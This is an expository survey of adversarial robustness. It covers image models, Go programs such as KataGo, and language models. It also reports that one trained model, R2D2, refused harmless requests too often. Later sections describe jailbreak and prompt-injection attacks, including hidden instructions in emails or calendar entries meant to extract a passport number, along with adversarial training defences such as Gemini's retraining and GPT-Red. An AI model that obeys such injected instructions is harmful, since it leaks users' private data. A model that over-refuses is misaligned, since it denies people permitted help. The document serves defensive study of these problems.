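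*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises a study in which Feather and colleagues made metamers from more than a dozen image networks and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. Metamers from early layers were still fairly recognisable, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guess. Of the remedies tried, adversarial training made the metamers most recognisable, though it did not close the gap between people and the networks.

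The images that Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt are effectively metamers of a network's last hidden layer. The robust network's images looked like the target object, while the ordinary network's mostly did not, which agrees with Feather and colleagues' finding. Adversarial training thus brings a network's invariances closer to human ones, even though its objective covers only perturbations within epsilon.

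The remaining differences seem to be partly specific to each network. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised a network's metamers more easily when other networks could recognise them too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) uses this by building one metamer for several networks, switching between them every few steps. Late-layer metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable, but those built for a group could look natural, whether the networks were ordinary or robust.

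## Whether a larger epsilon leads to global robustness

The objective of adversarial training covers only perturbations within epsilon, but raising epsilon until the perturbation set covers every image fails to produce a useful model. At an L-infinity limit of 1, only a model that gives all images the same label can be robust. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, point out that such a model is useless even though no perturbation changes its prediction. Robustness starts to require wrong labels well below that limit, as soon as the perturbation set includes images that belong to another class.

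### The smallest change that alters the true label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define where this happens for each image. Let $O(x)$ be the label people would give to $x$, with $\bot$ now standing for images that people can't label. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the smallest perturbation that changes the class has size

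$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert \Delta \rVert : O(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

If a perturbation changes an input's true class but the model's prediction stays the same, the result is an invariance-based adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues call ordinary adversarial examples sensitivity-based. Robust accuracy counts sensitivity-based examples as errors but invariance-based ones as successes, because the model still predicts the original label.

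In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. Shifting the same 3 slightly to one side can change more than 20 pixels, but it remains a 3. If epsilon is below 20 pixels, training doesn't include the shift, so the model may misclassify the shifted digit, though it might happen to resist changes it wasn't trained on. If epsilon is 20 or more, a model that is robust within it must call the 5 a 3. No epsilon makes the training objective rule out both errors.

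The same mismatch exists for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple with a perturbation of L2 norm 19. Random noise of the same norm left the bird easy to recognise.

A better distance than a norm might avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance aligned with human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task. They call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify any image, because a new image would always be closest to the example from its own class. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance as 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others.

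So a perceptual distance such as LPIPS can't be perfectly aligned unless it already contains a solution to the task. But an imperfect distance can still be better than a norm, as perceptual adversarial training showed.

### The MNIST study

To find out how small $\varepsilon^*$ is in practice, Tramèr and colleagues built perturbations without using any model. For each test digit, they searched the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then moved every pixel of the test digit towards that target as far as the L-infinity limit allowed. A second version changed only the few groups of pixels that mattered most. One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand.

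Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Perturbation | Made by | Digits whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 pixels, by any amount | Algorithm | 55% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

At 0.3, the standard limit for MNIST, an attacker can therefore change the true label of at least a fifth of the digits. At 0.4, a person with an image editor can do so for most of them. These figures are lower bounds, because a better search might find changes that the algorithm and the person missed.

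A larger training epsilon looks like an improvement by the usual measure. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks with PGD at four values of epsilon and scored their predictions against the original labels.

| Training epsilon | Accuracy under PGD at 0.3 | Accuracy under PGD at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

However, on the digits whose human label had changed, agreement with people fell as the training epsilon rose. For changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label to 33% of these digits, while a network trained with PGD at 0.3 gave it to none. The 33% is based on only about 21 digits. The pattern was the same on a larger set of digits with a few altered pixels, where the ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time and a network designed to resist such changes agreed 38% of the time. Even a network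 trained at 0.2 did worse than the ordinary one on changes of 0.3 or more, so excessive invariance can extend beyond the training epsilon when robustness does not.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an epsilon of 0.4. It kept the original label on 96 of the 100 automated examples at that epsilon. It agreed with people on 60% or 63% of them (the paper gives both figures) and on 12% of the handmade examples. A model that never changed its answer would agree with people about as often, since people had changed their labels on 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label on images that people now label differently.

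### How a model can be too robust and still accurate

Tramèr and colleagues attribute such a model's good performance on ordinary test digits to features that predict the label in the dataset and are very hard to change, but don't define the class. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even under L-infinity noise of 0.4, though nobody would define an 8 that way.

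They illustrate this with a variant of Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem. The true label is the sign of a feature that equals $+1/2$ or $-1/2$. A second feature equals $+1$ or $-1$ and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but the dataset's collectors removed unusual examples, so in the remaining data it nearly always matches the label. A classifier that uses only the second feature therefore has almost perfect robust accuracy, even at an epsilon of 0.99. Yet changing the first feature by slightly more than 0.5 flips the true label without changing the classifier's prediction.

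A test set collected in the same way can't reveal the fault. Tramèr and colleagues therefore tried data augmentation, which adds changes known to preserve the label. They trained networks on digits that an attacker first rotated and shifted slightly and then perturbed within epsilon. This made high robust accuracy harder to reach at large epsilons, as expected if the model is learning less from accidental features. The networks' labels matched people's more often than those of networks trained without augmentation, but at large epsilons they still matched less often than an ordinary network's.

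### Larger limits on photographs

Most of this evidence comes from MNIST, whose nearly black-and-white digits are unlike photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image task on which networks had become robust to such large perturbations. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is much smaller, at 8/255, and at that limit people in the human test described earlier judged only about 7% of attacked images invalid.

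The problem also grows with epsilon on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study by Sharif and colleagues in which L-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Some defences had already aimed for robustness to larger changes, of up to 32/255.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens between these sizes by training the same CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and at 16/255. The last column gives accuracy under GAMA, a strong gradient attack.

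| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| PGD at 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRADES at 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES at 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |

Doubling epsilon in PGD training raised robust accuracy at the larger limit by 11 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points. The same change made TRADES less robust at both limits, so training on larger perturbations doesn't always make a model more robust even to those perturbations.

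Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of ordinary accuracy to conflicting labels. In their example, an attack within an epsilon of 16/255 makes a frog look partly like a deer, but the training label is still "frog". Poor optimization may also contribute. They cite Shaeiri and colleagues, who found that training at a large epsilon stalls early and works better if it starts from a network trained at a small epsilon.

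The proposed remedy, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, raises epsilon gradually and, once perturbations become visible, alternates between two kinds of training step. In one, a penalty discourages the attack from increasing the LPIPS distance, so the image should still look like the original, and the network learns to give both the same output. In the other, an ordinary attack may add features of another class, so the training target blends the network's outputs for the original and for a more strongly perturbed version. This lets the network predict partly "deer" for a frog that looks partly like a deer.

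On a wide CIFAR-10 network, this method kept ordinary accuracy at 85.3%, within a tenth of a point of the best earlier method, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 56.2% to 58.0%. At 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues used two gradient-free attacks whose perturbations tend to leave the object recognisable, and accuracy rose from 30.9% to 35.3%. These gains are real but modest. The method also relies on the network's own predictions in place of human labels, so it can only be as well aligned with people as the network already is.

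The right epsilon also varies between images. Addepalli and colleagues observed that high-contrast photographs keep their apparent class under perturbations large enough to change the apparent class of low-contrast ones. This favours giving each training image its own epsilon, as Balaji and colleagues had proposed in 2019, to avoid training on perturbations that are too large for it. But within a single image, a small change in one direction may alter the class while a larger change in another may not, and a separate epsilon for each image can't correct for this.

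### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, even at the standard limits. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* compared networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset and limit | All matches | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
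| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

About half of the 184 comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Some of the robust networks were also trained on extra images, which probably makes the loss of accuracy look smaller. Only two of the four groups contain a robust network that beats its ordinary counterpart, in both cases by at most 0.4 points.

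Researchers disagree about whether this cost is inherent. Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem gives one argument that it is. If the strong feature matches the label with probability $p$, they prove that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

once epsilon is large enough to reverse the weak features. With $p$ at 0.95, as in the worked example, a classifier that is 96% accurate can have at most 76% robust accuracy. More training data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself.

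Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split robust error into two parts in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES. The natural error is the share of examples the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within epsilon of a point it labels differently. For a fixed model, a larger epsilon can only increase the boundary error. Training can reduce it by moving the decision boundary away from the data, but this may put some examples on the wrong side.

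Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real images of different classes are far enough apart to leave room for the boundary. They measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212, or about 54/255, on CIFAR-10.

If any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations smaller than $r$. Such a perturbation leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other. This proof doesn't apply to Tsipras and colleagues' problem because its normal distributions overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on images comes from the training methods.

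For CIFAR-10, this argument covers limits of up to about 27/255, well above the usual 8/255. It shows that a suitable classifier exists, but building it would require knowing every image that each class can contain. The gap between the images in a dataset can also contain meaningful images. Half the MNIST distance is about 0.37, but people already saw different digits after changes of 0.3. The nearest-class classifier would keep the old label on those digits, so it would misclassify them despite having perfect robust accuracy.

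There is some evidence that, at the standard limits, better training reduces the accuracy on unaltered images that is lost in exchange for robustness. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. According to *VanillaBench*, the average accuracy of robust ImageNet networks on unaltered images rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, although their architectures also improved.

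### When adversarial examples are unavoidable

Some theorems show that, given assumptions about the data, no classifier can be robust beyond a certain epsilon. They rely on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where a small region can be close to almost every point.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The task is to tell which sphere a point lies on. They prove that if a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average L2 distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of

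$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles this, to about 0.21. Two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.4 apart.

The trained networks came close to this limit. One made no errors on 20 million random points, but PGD found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. The attack kept each point on its own sphere, so the true label never changed. The theorem doesn't make these errors inevitable, because a perfect classifier has none, and a simpler network with unlimited training data learned such a classifier. For this problem, making a network more robust means removing its remaining errors, even when they are very rare.

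Jacobsen and colleagues used the same spheres to show that one classifier can be too sensitive and too invariant at once. Their classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. An attacker can shift part of an outer point's distance into those 10 coordinates, and the classifier then places the point on the inner sphere. The attacker can also move an inner point along those coordinates until it lies on the outer sphere, and the classifier still places it on the inner one.

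Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the geometric argument to images, treated as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Take a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of $\epsilon$, with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

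Here $U$ is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution over the cube. For uniformly distributed images, $U$ is 1, and more than 99.9% of them are vulnerable at an epsilon of 1. An adversarial example here is any nearby point that the classifier assigns to another class, even if that class is correct, so the theorem applies even to a classifier that is always correct.

At the usual L2 epsilon of 0.5, the formula guarantees nothing unless $U$ is below about 15. Real photographs are far too concentrated for that. If a class of CIFAR-10 images used only half the range of each of its 3,072 numbers, $U$ would be at least $2^{3072}$, and the guarantee would begin only at an epsilon of about 18, a third of the cube's diagonal. The result is weaker still for L-infinity attacks, whose epsilon can't usefully exceed 1.

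Shafahi and colleagues also show that high dimension alone isn't the cause. Replacing every MNIST pixel with a block of four identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions, but it also doubles both the L2 norm of the images and the L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier. They found that CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool than networks for these enlarged digits, although both kinds of image have about the same number of dimensions. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of photographs, which makes $U$ smaller, and suspect that adversarially trained MNIST networks are already near the theoretical limit.

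Gilmer and colleagues, however, constructed an artificial set of errors on MNIST that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. The errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate lay at an average distance of only 1.3. So no theorem based on the error rate alone can explain that network's vulnerability, and its robustness could increase substantially before its error rate had to fall.

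*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) objects that the earlier impossibility theorems came without experiments showing that real datasets meet their assumptions. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had partly addressed this by estimating, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, how quickly a small set of errors comes within reach of the other images. In most settings, the best models had far more robust error than this geometry requires. The estimates don't prove that a better model exists, since labels or other properties of the data may impose stricter limits. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that labels are essential for finding the true limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere theorem probably doesn't by itself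 explain practical adversarial examples.

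## Repeated training against new attackers in Go programs and language models

Most of the attackers considered so far could only change an image within a size limit. In the board game Go, an opponent can play any legal move, and someone attacking a language model can write any text. A small size limit doesn't cover these options, so developers train in rounds. They find an attack that works, train the model to resist it and then look for another. This produces a robust model only if there are eventually no new attacks that work.

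### Go as a favourable case

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose the game because robustness should be easier to achieve in Go programs than in image or language models. The best programs play far better than people, each turn allows a limited number of moves, and resisting an attack never conflicts with playing well.

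*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacker that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, although human amateurs can beat the attacker. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the ring. It learned this by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it could run on any position without access to the weights or gradients.

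Attacks on Go programs have no epsilon, so Tseng and colleagues define robustness in other ways. They ask whether a program avoids game-losing mistakes that a person wouldn't make, how much computation it takes to train an attacker that beats the program, and whether the program can overcome a weakness by searching longer before each move. They measure search in visits, and about 64 visits per move are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

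### KataGo's repairs

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of training games, initially 0.08%, from positions typical of the ring attack. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original attacker. Researchers then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and the attacker began to win again. The table combines results from Tseng and colleagues, from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, and from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the Go research written by the research institute FAR.AI.

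| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repairs | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Same attacker | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Ring attack, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
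| May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from capturing one in return. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo, but the attack worked less well when KataGo searched longer.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to its training. An attacker using a larger, oblong ring still won more than half its games against the May 2024 network. The two later networks had received over twice as much adversarial training as the May 2023 one, but the attackers' win rates were no lower. The attackers had also trained for longer by then, so the extra adversarial training may still have helped.

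### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

KataGo's developer mainly wanted the program to play well, while Tseng and colleagues put more weight on robustness. They ran nine rounds of training, first training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the new KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

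With at least 16 visits, each new Go program usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues attribute this build-up of defences to training data that still included games from every earlier round. In the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, by contrast, each correction undid the previous one.

But after nine rounds, the final attacker still won 42% of its games against the final program at 65,536 visits. All the attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside. People hardly notice these differences and can defend against every version about equally well. KataGo therefore seems to have learned to defend against particular kinds of ring without learning to defend against rings in general.

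Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had taken no part in the nine rounds. With less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, it learned to win 81% of its games when the program used 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4% and had stopped improving. The original attacker had quickly learned to win at higher visit counts against the unrepaired KataGo, so the nine rounds made the program harder to beat when it searched more.

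As with images, a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the programs they had trained against. The round-nine attacker beat those programs, even when the programs searched for a long time, so the earlier attackers had probably got stuck in training.

The weakness also appears in a different type of network. Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, and a retrained ring attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They suspect the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program only plays opponents like itself.

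Human experts can also carry out several of these attacks. The Go champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat top programs with deliberately senseless moves, even when the program starts with a nine-stone advantage, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark fits the earlier results, but it is not a measured win rate.

### Why text has no obvious epsilon

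An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can't do the same to a token, because tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed list. Counting the changed tokens doesn't give a good limit either, because adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while adding a long irrelevant paragraph can leave its meaning unchanged.

Much of the research concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. A common perturbation set lets the attacker append a suffix of fixed length. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different 20-token suffixes. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that gradient methods can't generate text attacks directly, because splitting text into tokens isn't a differentiable operation. GCG, a standard search method, needs hundreds of thousands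 of model evaluations to build one suffix, which is far too slow for an inner maximization that has to run throughout training.

### Perturbing the embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, put the epsilon ball there. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the attacker may add a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each embedding, as long as

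$$\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

They set epsilon at 5% to 10% of the average size of a model's embeddings and used ten attack steps. The attack looks for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful answer $\hat{y}$ most likely. One of their two methods, called CAT, then minimizes

$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta),$$

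where $f_\theta$ gives the probability of an answer and $y$ is a refusal. This makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. A further term trains the model on ordinary conversations, since otherwise it could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

This epsilon doesn't correspond directly to a change in text. Two embeddings of equal length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times that length apart, which is 14 to 28 times epsilon, so the ball around a token usually contains no other token. The attack also can't add tokens, as suffix attacks do. Even perfect robustness within the ball wouldn't guarantee robustness to text attacks, so Xhonneux and colleagues had to test whether the robustness carried over.

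Adversarial training on embeddings made five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters much more resistant to GCG, and also to AutoDAN and PAIR, which produce more varied jailbreaks. In the best cases, no attack succeeded. But the tests used only 40 harmful requests, and zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, took 299 times as much computation.

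Xhonneux and colleagues also found that R2D2's robustness came partly from refusing too much. The model often refused harmless requests written in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones. Earlier evaluations missed this because they formatted prompts as chat messages when testing safety but not when testing usefulness.

Later methods combine the two kinds of attack. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some token attacks to embedding training and takes about as long to run. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified attention model to explain why training within an embedding ball helps against attacks on the original input.

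### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the network. The reasoning is that a model's internal activations encode meaning and behaviour, as *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) notes, so one perturbation there might have the same effect as many different texts. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the activations at some layer and $g_\theta$ the rest of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective as

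$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \epsilon}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big) - L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \hat{y}\big).$$

The attacker tries to make the harmless answer $y$ unlikely and the harmful answer $\hat{y}$ likely, and training does the reverse. That paper's version sets epsilon to 6.0 and uses 16 steps of PGD to perturb the embeddings and the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24.

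The figure of 6.0 is hard to interpret because activations differ in scale between models, and no one can tell from a perturbed activation whether the request is still the same. Some perturbations may correspond to no possible text, and some dangerous texts may move the activations further than 6.0. Researchers therefore also need to test the method on real text. Xhonneux and colleagues report an encouraging result from earlier work, in which latent training sometimes made a model more likely to forget hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in its training data.

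### Generalization to longer and different attacks

For suffix attacks, length can take the place of epsilon. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that training on suffixes of length $\Theta(\sqrt{M})$ is enough to resist suffixes of length $\Theta(M)$. If the attacker's suffixes become 100 times longer, the training suffixes need to become only about 10 times longer. Experiments on five real language models, trained on GCG suffixes of various lengths, also supported the idea.

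This saves a useful amount of compute, because long suffixes take the most to find. The robustness also extends well beyond the training limit, which adversarial training on images often fails to achieve. But both the training and test attacks are suffixes, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested whether this kind of training protects against other kinds of attack. It trained a defender together with an attacker model that writes readable prompts, then ran several established attacks afresh against the trained defender. On a Qwen model, the success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2% for PAIR and from 48.8% to 10.0% for TAP, both of which write readable prompts. It fell from 61.6% to 25.3% for GCG, whose suffixes need not be readable. Training against readable prompts thus helped against both kinds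 of attack, but more against readable ones.

Success rates like these depend on how much computation the attacker and defender use. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) argues that experiments that fix the amount of computation and test only a few model sizes support only limited conclusions, because a larger attack budget, more adversarial training or a bigger model could change the result drastically.

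### Retraining Gemini against prompt injection

Developers now also use adversarial training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that a model reads while doing a task. If the attack works, the model follows those instructions instead of the user's, for example by sending private data to the attacker.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 this way. The team collected thousands of successful injections, paired them with responses that ignored the hidden instructions, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. They also used reinforcement learning.

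This largely worked against old attacks. A set of 1,799 prompts built to attack Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues then reran their attack methods against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the success rates of these new attacks, which tried to extract a passport number through an email or calendar tool.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
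|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (readable text) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (readable text) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate across the six tests fell from 89% to 42%. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, and TAP remained almost as successful as before on the calendar tool. Robustness to random tokens did carry over to the calendar tool. Some of the change may not be due to adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability may have made it more susceptible to attacks in readable language.

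Adding an instruction that warned the model not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success rate on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so most of the reduction in this test came from the warning.

### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained at a much larger scale, using reinforcement learning, to attack a varied group of other models. It can test an attack on its target and use the response to revise the attack before submitting it. Attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, while those trained against many learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

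OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the new model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are placed in the conversation itself rather than in outside content. One class of attack that had succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 now succeeds less than 10%. OpenAI also checked that the model had not become robust by refusing legitimate requests, and found its general abilities unaffected.

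GPT-5.6 was less robust to attacks chosen to be difficult. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out some datasets and all coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted just over 50% to 89% of attacks across these tests, although scoring errors sometimes make 100% unattainable.

In another exercise, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and adapt its attacks to it, in scenarios unlike those either model had trained on. GPT-5.6 ran without the additional safeguards that surround a deployed model, and fewer than 4% of the attempts succeeded. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a rate of about 3.8% and notes that many attempts would still produce a sizable number of successes. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 18 attempts and a 98%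 chance after 100. Real attempts aren't independent, since some tasks are probably much harder to attack than others.

This is a stronger test than replaying old attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In Go, each repaired program also lost only a few percent of its games to the attacker from the previous round. The attackers recovered when Tseng and colleagues trained them further against the repaired program. The equivalent test here would be to train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6.

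### Higher costs or a longer list of known attacks

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI repeatedly trains its browser agent, Atlas, against new attacks. An automated attacker finds a new class of injection, and OpenAI trains the agent on it and releases the update, ideally before outsiders discover the same attack. OpenAI doesn't expect to solve prompt injection completely and compares it to online scams, which also keep changing. It argues for continuing the training because each round makes a successful attack harder to carry out.

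The Go results partly support this argument. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* found that each gain in the attacker's win rate took more computation against the repaired KataGo than against the original. It suggested that much more adversarial training might make attacks require too much computation to be practical. Over the nine rounds Tseng and colleagues ran, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. A developer can therefore fix a known attack with relatively little computation, but has to do the much larger search that finds it.

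Training the final attacker still took only 26% as much computation as training the final program, including the program's original training. An outside attacker also doesn't need to find every weakness, whereas a developer would like to. For Gemini, the number of queries needed to build an attack didn't rise consistently. TAP's best calendar attack took 4,320 queries against Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 against Gemini 2.5.

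On a pessimistic reading, each round of training protects only against the attacks found so far and some similar ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, makes this argument about detectors of malicious text. If a developer trains a detector on the benchmark's attacks, the attacker can run the same search again on the new detector, and can do so after every retraining. Shi and colleagues likewise consider it infeasible to list every possible attack, so they don't call Gemini truly robust.

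The two readings are compatible, because a round of training can make attacks harder without removing the underlying weakness. They differ on whether attacks will eventually become prohibitively hard. In Go, people can see what the attacks have in common, but the program did not learn it in nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of varied attacks might still work, and GPT-Red's varied opponents are a step in that direction. CaMeL and ROPE, the strongest defences in *AutoDojo*, instead restrict where the values in an agent's actions may come from, so they don't depend on recognising malicious text.
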